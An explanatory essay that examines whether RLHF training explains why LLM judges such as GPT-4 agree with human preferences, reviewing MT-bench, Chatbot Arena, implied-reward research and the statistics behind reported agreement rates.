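# Language models as judges of chatbots: does training on human feedback make them track human preferences?

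## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted to score a chatbot's reply or choose between two replies. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots without having people read every answer. Several groups tried the idea in the first half of 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) say theirs, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, was the first systematic study. They proposed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could stand in for people, reasoning that such models learn from human feedback and so already share human preferences, though the method could work even if that reasoning were wrong.

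### Why chatbots were hard to compare in early 2023

Most benchmarks of the time consisted of closed questions with short answers that a program could check. MMLU, a widely used one, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. But users mostly asked for other kinds of help. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the requests that people had sent to OpenAI's early models. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering.

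A request for a travel post about Hawaii has no single correct answer. Older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which come from translation and summarisation, count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Two good travel posts may share few words or phrases, and usually nobody has written a reference. Zheng and colleagues therefore dismissed these scores as ineffective for open-ended questions.

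Multiple-choice tests also barely distinguished a finished assistant from its base model, which is the same model before it was trained to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% for the base version of GPT-4 and 74.0% for the finished version on a set of multiple-choice exams. But in experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters preferred the assistant InstructGPT to its base model, GPT-3, in about 85% of comparisons. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT tended to lower scores on several public benchmarks, though the team greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training.

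Zheng and colleagues illustrated the gap with LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and Vicuna-13B, an assistant they had built from it. Asked a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, both models answered that the money supply grows. A follow-up question asked how this affects daily life, with three examples. LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna wrote short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. LLaMA scored 47.0 on MMLU and Vicuna scored 52.1. On open-ended questions, which GPT-4 marked out of ten, they scored 2.61 and 6.39. A smaller Vicuna, trained on only about 3,000 conversations, gained two points on MMLU over its base model and more than doubled its mark from GPT-4. These marks are evidence about human preference only if GPT-4 is a sound judge, which was itself in question. The InstructGPT result does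 not have this problem, because its judges were people.

That left human evaluation, which Zheng and colleagues regarded as the gold standard but also as exceptionally slow and costly.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained on a very large collection of documents to do one thing, predict the next piece of text. When given a question, it continues the text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through further training, responded to the same opening with two sentences that named Bush and gave his dates in office.

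Post-training is all the training a model gets after the base stage. It usually begins by teaching the model to imitate good replies to requests. Vicuna was trained this way, on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds training based on which of several replies people prefer.

Ouyang and colleagues used the method that became standard, working with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example replies for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same request. Each ranking yields pairs with a winner and a loser, six pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. A second language model, the reward model, learned from these pairs to score any reply with a single number. In the last stage, the chatbot wrote replies to a set of requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted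 the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot close to the version trained by imitation, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising too hard for its scores produces high-scoring replies that people don't like. No person judged replies in this stage, so human preferences reached the chatbot only through the reward model.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the contractors' choices to the reward model's numbers. If reply A has reward a and reply B has reward b, the chance that a person prefers A is:

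P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives A a 2 and B a 1. The formula then puts the chance that A wins at 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the contractor's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the contractor picked A and about four times as large (1.31) if the contractor picked B, in which case training lowers A's reward relative to B's. Lambert points out that only the gap between rewards matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another reply to the same request.

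Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure for training on human feedback fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. OpenAI disclosed that it used RLHF to train GPT-4, but not how it built the dataset or the details of the training method. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose comparisons shaped GPT-4, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a judge, or how much those comparisons shaped it.

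RLHF has also become a smaller part of post-training. Lambert divides current post-training into imitation, training on preferences (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A judge model from 2026 has typically gone through all three, so its behaviour is harder to attribute to any one of them.

### How the proposal took shape

The first trial came before the paper, in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post published on 30 March 2023 by a group of students and academics from Berkeley and other universities to introduce the Vicuna chatbot. To evaluate it, the group had GPT-4 write 80 questions in eight categories, collected answers from five chatbots, and asked GPT-4 to rate them. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the exercise "fun and non-scientific", warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and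 mathematics, and did not check the ratings against human votes. It said it tried GPT-4 because it was curious whether the model's capabilities had reached a human-like level. The post does not mention RLHF. The argument for LLM judges was originally based on general ability, and the appeal to human feedback was added about ten weeks later.

The researchers collected human votes in two ways to test whether GPT-4's decisions matched people's. One was MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Because the questions are fixed, people and models can judge the same replies under controlled conditions.

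Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type anything they like, receive replies from two unnamed chatbots, and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the chatbots' names. It opened in late April 2023, and on 3 May Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published a first ranking in *Chatbot Arena*, based on Elo, the rating system used in chess. Visitors cast around 30,000 votes in the first month. By December, with more than 130,000 votes collected, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which gave more stable ratings. Reward models use the same formula for single replies instead of whole chatbots.

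LLM judges were part of public chatbot rankings as early as June 2023, when LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023) listed MT-bench scores from GPT-4 alongside ratings from human votes and MMLU scores.

### What a judge takes in and returns

Zheng and colleagues described three formats. In each, the judge is an ordinary chatbot with written instructions, and it ends its response in a fixed form so that a program can extract the decision. We call this decision the judge's verdict, to distinguish it from a person's vote.

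| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two replies, labelled A and B | A short explanation, then A, B or a tie |
| Single-answer grading | The question and one reply | A short explanation, then a score from 1 to 10 |
| Reference-guided grading | The question, a reference answer, and one or two replies | A comparison with the reference, with corrections of any mistakes, then a choice or a score |

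The standard instructions tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. When the judge compares two replies, the instructions also tell it to ignore their order, their length and the names of the assistants. Experiments have to test whether a model follows these instructions. For two-turn questions, the judge sees both conversations in full, because GPT-4 sometimes mixed up which chatbot had written which earlier reply when the prompt included only part of the exchange.

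Pairwise comparison is the closest match to what a voter does in Chatbot Arena, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of chatbots. Forty chatbots make 780 pairs, while single-answer grading involves only forty sets of replies. However, single-answer grading can miss small differences between two good replies, and its scores may shift when someone uses a different judge model. The reference format is for questions with a right answer, mainly in mathematics. In the tests, the judge model first solved the problem by itself, and the researchers then put its solution in the prompt as the reference.

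LLM judges and reward models do similar work, and Lambert classifies LLM judges under generative reward modelling. But their standards come from different sources. A standard reward model is trained on thousands of human comparisons to output a single number as its score. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-4 was not trained specifically to act as a judge, so its judgments depended on a paragraph of instructions and what it had learned in earlier training.

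### The claim itself

Zheng and colleagues appeal to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a single sentence of their paper's introduction. After proposing models such as GPT-4 as a surrogate for people, they write that because these models "are often trained with RLHF, they already exhibit strong human alignment". This claim, the RLHF hypothesis, is that RLHF training makes models match human preferences when they act as judges.

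RLHF trains a model to write replies that people like, which is a different task from judging other chatbots' replies. "Human alignment" could mean that a model behaves as people wish or that it ranks replies as people would, and the argument depends on the second meaning. The paper does not compare a judge before and after RLHF. Its main result is that GPT-4's verdicts matched human votes more than 80% of the time when both picked a winner, about as often as people matched one another.

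That result supports the claim that judges agree with people, at least for these chatbots, these questions and these voters, but it doesn't show why they agree. GPT-4 differed from weaker models in size, data and general competence as well as in its human feedback. Human feedback may have taught it to share people's preferences, or it might agree with people simply because it can tell a good answer from a bad one, as people often can. These explanations lead to different predictions when people prefer a worse reply, such as one that is fluent but wrong. A judge that has absorbed human preferences should side with the voters, while one that relies on its own competence should choose the correct reply. If human feedback explains the agreement, developers who want better judges would have reason to collect more and better human comparisons; if competence explains it, they would have reason to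 use the most capable model.

Zheng and colleagues also claimed that the method is scalable and explainable. Scalability means that benchmarks need less human labour and developers can test new versions quickly. Shortly before, researchers from the same circle had been more reserved. They wrote in the launch post for Chatbot Arena that they were collecting human votes partly because the GPT-4 pipeline behind the Vicuna results did not offer scalable, incremental ratings. Explainability refers to the text that comes with each verdict. In the Federal Reserve example, GPT-4 wrote that LLaMA's answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples, which a reader can check against the answer. Zheng and colleagues concluded that such explanations make a judge's outputs interpretable. They do in the sense that a person can read them and disagree, but it would take separate evidence to show that the stated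 reasons produced the verdict.

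## Why would training on human feedback make a model a good judge?

RLHF trains a chatbot to write replies, so any effect on its judging would be a by-product. Zheng and colleagues do not describe how this would happen, but their one-sentence argument can be rebuilt in four steps:

1. People's votes shape the reward model.
2. The reward model shapes which replies the chatbot gives.
3. The chatbot's probabilities for different replies therefore carry information about what people prefer.
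4. A judging prompt brings that information out as a verdict.

The mathematics of RLHF supports this chain as far as the probabilities. It does not show that a judging prompt draws on them.

### From votes to replies

Training a reward model on votes assumes that one number per reply can summarise people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority must prefer A to C. Real groups of voters need not behave that way. For the model to be a good judge, the voters must also have tastes similar to those of the people it will stand in for. OpenAI's contractors were not the same group as the visitors to Chatbot Arena.

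Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or give only the overall result. A single vote for one response looks the same whether 55% or 95% of people would have voted for it, so the reward model has to estimate the strength of a preference from votes on similar pairs.

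Many recent models are trained on comparisons judged by a language model instead of people. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO, a training method described below, and its relatives now consist of choices made by a strong language model, although companies still regard human comparisons as a major advantage. A chatbot trained on such choices can learn human preferences only indirectly. If it judges well, human feedback can explain this only if the model that made the choices had itself learned people's preferences.

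The second step assumes that the optimisation works and that the reward model stays accurate as the chatbot starts writing replies unlike those the contractors ranked.

### What training leaves in the probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible reply, found by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces of text. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability of reply y to request x before RLHF, and π(y|x) its probability afterwards. RLHF looks for the π that maximises:

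average of r(x,y) − β × divergence of π from π_ref

Here r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the replies that the chatbot now gives, and β sets how much a departure from the starting model costs. Lambert works through the derivation of the best possible solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

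r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given request, so it cancels when we compare two replies. The remaining term, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the implied reward. It measures how much training has raised a reply's probability, which can be very different from how probable the reply now is.

Suppose β is 1 and two replies to the same request change as follows:

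| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Ratio | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| Reply 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |

The chatbot is still two and a half times as likely to give reply 2. But training tripled the probability of reply 1 and raised that of reply 2 by only half, so reply 1 has the higher implied reward. The difference in reward is about 0.69, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 2/3 chance that a person prefers reply 1. Real replies are long and have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. The result also depends on β. If β were 0.1, departures from the starting model would be penalised only lightly, and even a slight preference would change the probabilities a lot. The same shift would then imply only a 52% chance that a person prefers reply 1.

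Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this identity to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. It puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot until those rewards fit the recorded choices. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

In the best case for the RLHF hypothesis, a perfectly trained chatbot and its starting model would together contain all of the reward model's information about which of two replies is better. They would contain no other information about this, so they would also inherit the reward model's mistakes.

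Actual chatbots fall short of that optimum. Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-trained models gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Most scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four open models with about seven billion parameters each scored between 40% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Length explains part of this, because preferred replies tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. With a correction for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%.

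As the worked example shows, a low score need not mean that training failed. Reply 2 stayed more likely even though people preferred reply 1. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated what perfect training on the dataset's preferences would have achieved from the same starting models. The real models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of the middle estimates. That comparison is somewhat harsh, since the models may not have been trained on those preferences. But DPO also rarely reversed a wrong ordering in practice, and the team proved that even mild errors in the starting model can be nearly impossible for DPO to correct.

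Models that wrote better replies did not always rank replies better. Early in training, the share of comparisons that a model's replies won and its accuracy in ranking given replies moved together. Once the model had drifted far from its starting point, they moved in opposite directions.

### How reliable is the implied reward?

These rankings used the plain probabilities. The implied reward corrects for the starting model, so it has to be tested separately. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared it with an ordinary reward model, which they call explicit. Both started as the same language model and were trained on the same comparisons with the same penalty for wrong predictions. The explicit reward model had an extra output layer that turned the model's internal representation of the request and reply into a score, while the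 implicit reward model's score was calculated from the probabilities using the formula above.

The simplest experiment used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four replies that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the rewards of the reworded replies in the wrong direction.

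Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a training step on one reply changes the reward for another. In an explicit reward model, the change depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the two replies are, and these largely encode meaning. In an implicit reward model, it also depends on the exact words. Different wordings share a fixed total probability, so making "I agree" more likely can make "That is my view too" less likely.

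The gap was smaller in realistic conditions. The researchers trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and measured how often each kind of reward model picked the preferred reply:

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same test pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
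| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, so they are not worse on every new kind of task. But when trained on mathematical data, they scored 51.5% on mathematics problems presented in a different style, while the explicit models scored 98.8%. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so the table measures how well reward models learn a given set of preferences, not how well they match people's preferences.

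Some researchers had suggested that implicit reward models are weak partly because they must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose answers are much easier to check than to find. The task is to find a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. A small implicit reward model learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it could not produce a single valid route. A model can therefore get better at recognising good answers without learning to write them, even when it uses the same probabilities for both.

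These results raise a problem for the RLHF hypothesis. An LLM judge mostly evaluates replies from other chatbots, whose wording differs from its own, and implied rewards were least reliable on such replies. If GPT-4 judges them well, its verdicts probably depend on more than its implied reward.

### What a judging prompt does instead

Prompting a chatbot for a verdict is a different computation from calculating a reply's implied reward. To calculate the implied reward, a researcher runs the reply through both the chatbot and its starting model, adds up the log-probabilities from each, and subtracts the starting model's total from the chatbot's. A verdict is the text that the chatbot generates after a judging prompt, and the starting model isn't used.

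RLHF adjusts the probability of replies to users' requests. Unless those requests include judging tasks, it affects the probability of answering "A" to a judging prompt only indirectly, through the parameters that the two tasks share. This could plausibly still improve judging, because learning to write well-organised answers may sharpen a chatbot's internal representations of good organisation, which could help it recognise that quality in other answers. But the RLHF objective doesn't require this, and a base model may already have learned to recognise good organisation from the reviews and marked essays in its training text.

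Razin and colleagues also studied reward models that answer a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. These were more robust to rewording than the implicit models and behaved much like the explicit ones, so a prompted judge may not share the implied reward's weakness. But these models were trained directly on the yes-or-no question, so their success is weak evidence about a chatbot trained only to write replies.

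*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly by comparing the two computations inside one model. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B, an open model, to follow instructions, using data that included 2,000 examples of judging. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several replies to each of 4,000 requests and scored them through a judging prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train it to favour the replies it had scored higher. After each round, they checked whether the model's verdicts and its implied rewards favoured the same reply.

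They disagreed on 48% to 52% of the pairs in every round, even for pairs from the previous round, on which the model had just trained. Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes. The earlier verdicts may have been poor, so that training fitted the implied reward to bad labels. Judging may also have failed to improve because the training did not supervise it directly.

The disagreement is weaker evidence of two conflicting standards than it first appears, because the model's prompted verdicts were right only about 50% of the time on a benchmark of reply pairs with known better answers. A judge that is close to guessing will disagree with almost anything about half the time. The preferences also came from the model rather than people, so the experiment did not test human feedback itself. It does show that training a model on preferences between replies can leave its judging no better than chance.

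Zhou and colleagues added a training penalty for disagreement between the two computations, which then agreed on most pairs. The labels on those pairs were more accurate than the labels from either computation alone, which suggests that each used some information the other lacked.

Lambert writes that AI companies now train the leading models extensively to judge, because the companies need this ability for their own work and many customers use it. When a 2026 model judges well, that training may be the reason, so its success is weak evidence for the 2023 argument that RLHF alone is enough to make a model a good judge.

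### Do good writers make good judges?

If feedback training taught models a single standard for both writing and judging, the models that write the most popular replies should also be the best judges. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested this with 15 post-trained models. They ranked the models as writers and as judges, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. They call a close match generation–evaluation consistency.

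Both rankings used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the reference judge. The models answered instructions from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 harder and more technical ones). GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and a model's rank as a writer depended on how often its answers won. Each model then judged the same pairs of answers, and its rank as a judge depended on how well its verdicts matched GPT-4o's, after correcting for chance agreement.

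GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders. If it changed its choice when the order changed, the researchers dropped the pair from the judging test. This removed more than half the items:

| Instructions | Items removed | Rank correlation without the filter | Rank correlation with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 58.3% | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Liu and colleagues argue that the filter removes pairs that are too close to call and pairs on which GPT-4o was guessing. That is reasonable, but the highest figures therefore describe clear-cut cases, while people comparing good chatbots often face close ones. The unfiltered figures are still substantial. A third benchmark, WildBench, which has a more balanced mix of requests, gave 0.94 with the filter. The correlations were generally much lower when other models,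 particularly small ones, replaced GPT-4o as the standard, although Llama 3 70B still gave about 0.9 on Arena-Hard.

The RLHF hypothesis predicts this pattern, but differences in general ability could also explain it. The 15 models ranged from about two billion to 72 billion parameters, and some were newer than others. A more capable model knows more and makes fewer mistakes, which improves its own answers and helps it find mistakes in other models' answers. So writing and judging skills would rise together even if human feedback had taught neither. Because every model had gone through post-training, the study could not show whether the pattern would appear without it.

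The correlation could also arise because both rankings rely on GPT-4o. A model that shares GPT-4o's preferences will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and will also agree with its verdicts, whatever people think. A correlation across models also does not show that any one model applies the same standard when writing and judging answers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models rejected their own answers to mathematics problems.

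Liu and colleagues used their finding to build AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how well they judge. It contains 2,671 pairs of answers with verdicts from GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Testing a new chatbot doesn't require anyone to judge its replies. The researchers compared AlignEval's ranking of 23 models with a version of Chatbot Arena's ranking adjusted for the style of the replies.

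| Benchmark | What it measures | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Whether replies obey instructions that a program can check | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | How often an LLM judge prefers a model's replies | 0.91 |
| AlignEval (Claude) | Agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts | 0.89 |
| AlignEval (GPT-4o) | Agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts | 0.86 |
| HelpSteer3 | Agreement with people's strong preferences | 0.81 |
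| AlpacaEval | How often an LLM judge prefers a model's replies | 0.76 |

So skill at judging predicts a chatbot's popularity with voters fairly well, and averaging the AlignEval and IFEval rankings raised the correlation to 0.95. But IFEval alone predicted popularity better than either version of AlignEval, even though it involves no preferences. It uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions on things like formatting. Since such a test can predict human votes this well, AlignEval's similar result is weak evidence that the judges have absorbed human preferences.

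Some individual results also point towards ability. Qwen 2 72B and Gemma 2 9B ranked 73rd and 74th in the Arena, so voters liked their replies about equally. But Qwen was a much better judge. It scored 69.8 on the GPT-4o version of AlignEval, compared with 38.6 for Gemma, and agreed much more often with the human preferences in HelpSteer3. Qwen also led by 53.3 to 38.5 on MixEval, which consists of questions with known answers. In this pair, skill at judging went with knowledge and model size rather than with how much people liked the replies.

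Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it as a judge, without improving its replies. So even a strong correlation between writing and judging may not hold when training targets only one of them. Researchers need to compare models that differ in little besides their feedback training to find out what human feedback contributes.

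## How closely did GPT-4 agree with people in the first tests?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested how often GPT-4 and people preferred the same chatbot reply, but not why they agreed. When both picked a winner, they agreed about 85% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other. That figure excludes the comparisons, about a third of the total, in which GPT-4 or the person picked no winner, and it depends heavily on which chatbots were tested.

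### The two experiments

In the MT-bench experiment, six chatbots answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B (another assistant built from LLaMA) and the base model LLaMA-13B. The 58 raters came from more than ten universities and were mostly graduate students. The researchers counted them as experts. Each rater judged at least 20 questions and earned $20, or about $35 an hour.

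Each rater saw a question with replies from two unnamed chatbots and voted on the first turn, then on the second. The instructions closely followed GPT-4's judging prompt but also asked raters to use the tie button sparingly. Raters could skip up to five questions and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. The experiment produced about 3,000 votes. The researchers also voted but left their own votes out of the main results.

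The second experiment used 3,000 votes sampled from the first 30,000 in Chatbot Arena. The sample came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered nine chatbots: the six from MT-bench, a smaller Vicuna, Koala-13B and Dolly-12B. Voters typed their own requests and could apply any standard they liked. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the same conversations.

Each Arena conversation had only one voter, so this experiment could not measure how often people agree with each other. The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore based only on MT-bench.

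### What counted as agreement

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type would give the same answer on a randomly chosen comparison. For agreement between people, the two judges had to be different raters.

Under this definition, a model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so the human agreement rate is 1/3. If GPT-4 chooses A, it agrees with two of the three raters, so its rate is 2/3. A judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore score above the human rate even if it is no better than a typical member of that majority.

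GPT-4 tended to favour whichever reply was shown first, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, with the replies in opposite orders. They recorded a winner only if GPT-4 chose the same reply both times, and a tie otherwise. A tie from GPT-4 could therefore mean either that it rated the replies equally or that its choice changed with their order.

The researchers then calculated two rates. One covers all comparisons and treats a tie as a third possible answer, so random guessing would score 33%. The other, non-tie agreement, covers only the comparisons in which both judges picked a winner, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for the first turn of MT-bench:

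| Judges compared | Agreement with ties counted | Comparisons | Non-tie agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (choosing between replies) and people | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| GPT-4 (scoring each reply separately) and people | 60% | 1,280 | 85% | 739 |
| People and other people | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |

The second-turn results were similar. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 82% of the time. With ties counted, people agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%).

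GPT-4's four-point lead on the first turn is too small to mean much. The 95% margin of error on that difference would be about four points even if every comparison were independent, and it is probably wider because the same raters and questions appear many times. The data support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but not that it agreed with them more often.

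*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) later compared GPT-4 and individual raters with the majority human vote on the 761 MT-bench comparisons that had at least two human votes. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched the majority 67% of the time and individual raters matched it 83% of the time. Most of the apparent gap arises because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority. Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison, with half credit when the votes split evenly, and got 67% for GPT-4 and 81% for raters on the first turn. If two people vote on each item and agree 63% of the time, this scoring rule alone gives them 63% plus half of the remaining 37%, or about 82%.

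### What the 85% leaves out

The 85% figure rests on 859 of 1,343 comparisons, or 64%. In the other 36%, the rater called a tie, GPT-4 did, or GPT-4's choice flipped with the order. The published rates and counts can be combined to show how all the comparisons turned out, to within about a percentage point:

| Judges compared | Same winner | Both tie | Opposite winners | Only one picked a winner |
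|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench, first turn: GPT-4 and people | 54% | 12% | 10% | 24% |
| MT-bench, first turn: people and other people | 54% | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Arena: GPT-4 and voters | 55% | 9% | 8% | 28% |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 and voters | 42% | 12% | 9% | 37% |
| Arena: Claude-v1 and voters | 40% | 13% | 8% | 39% |

The first two rows are better evidence for GPT-4 than the 85% figure. GPT-4 and a rater picked the same winner, picked opposite winners or disagreed about whether there was a tie about as often as two raters did. But they picked the same winner in only a little over half of all comparisons, which is much less impressive than the "over 80%" in the paper's abstract. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), which made the votes public, repeated the "over 80%" figure.

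Non-tie agreement can make a weak judge look good, because it counts only comparisons where both the judge and the voter picked a winner. A judge that declared a tie unless one reply was gibberish would score close to 100% and be almost useless. In the Arena rows, GPT-4 scored 87% on this measure, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the three look almost equally good. However, GPT-4 and the voter both picked a winner in 63% of comparisons, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude-v1. The votes were essentially the same for all three, so the difference comes from the models. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rarely picked the opposite winner to the voter, but they were much more likely than GPT-4 to call a tie or to change their verdict when the order of the replies was swapped.

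The gap is easier to see when ties are counted. GPT-4 agreed with voters 64% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude-v1. This measure also has a weakness, because a flipped verdict counts as agreement whenever the voter called a tie.

The models also agreed with each other more than with the voters. When any two of the three models both picked a winner in an Arena comparison, they picked the same one 94% to 96% of the time. The models may have shared a standard that the voters didn't, or individual votes may be noisy and the models may all have detected the same real differences in quality. The data cannot separate these explanations because each conversation has only one vote.

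In a 2024 follow-up, LMSYS had experts check some of the Arena votes. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They judged 160 battles for each of two pairs of chatbots:

| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Arena voters | 75.6% | 75.6% |
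| Each expert and Arena voters | 72.8%, 77.8% | 73.8%, 83.1% |
| GPT-4 and each expert | 81.0%, 78.5% | 76.3%, 79.3% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

GPT-4 agreed with ordinary voters about as often as the experts did. In the battles with Llama-2-13B, though, the experts agreed with each other considerably more than either agreed with GPT-4. LMSYS attributed most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such disagreements could show whether an LLM judge follows popular taste or relies on its own competence. GPT-4 agreed slightly more with each expert than with the voters for both pairs of chatbots, but with 160 battles per pair, differences of a few points could easily be chance.

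### Why weak chatbots raise the agreement rate

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how often GPT-4 agreed with people on each pair of chatbots, excluding ties. Agreement rose with the difference between the chatbots' win rates, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Nearly everyone can see when one reply is much better, but a choice between two similarly good replies depends more on taste and on small influences such as their order. GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, but in only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1.

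The overall agreement rate therefore depends partly on which chatbots are tested. Many of the comparisons in MT-bench were easy. Its six chatbots made 15 pairs, and nine of those included LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B. GPT-4 gave these two 2.6 and 4.5 out of ten, compared with 7.9 for GPT-3.5 and 9.0 for itself.

A judge's overall agreement with people depends partly on how many of the test's comparisons are close. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close comparisons and 98% of unequal ones. Its overall agreement would be 84% on a test with equal numbers of each, but about 76% on a test with four close comparisons for every unequal one.

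Leaving out ties raises the agreement rate again, because close comparisons end in ties more often than unequal ones. For example, if there are 100 comparisons of each kind, and half of the close ones and 5% of the unequal ones are ties, then 50 close comparisons and 95 unequal ones remain. The agreement rate rises from 84% to 88%.

Researchers in other fields have met the same problem. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that a few unusually good or bad translation systems in a test often led to false confidence in an automatic score. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) similarly warns that, in tests of search engines, adding systems of widely varying quality can raise a judge's correlation with people even if the judge can't tell the best systems apart.

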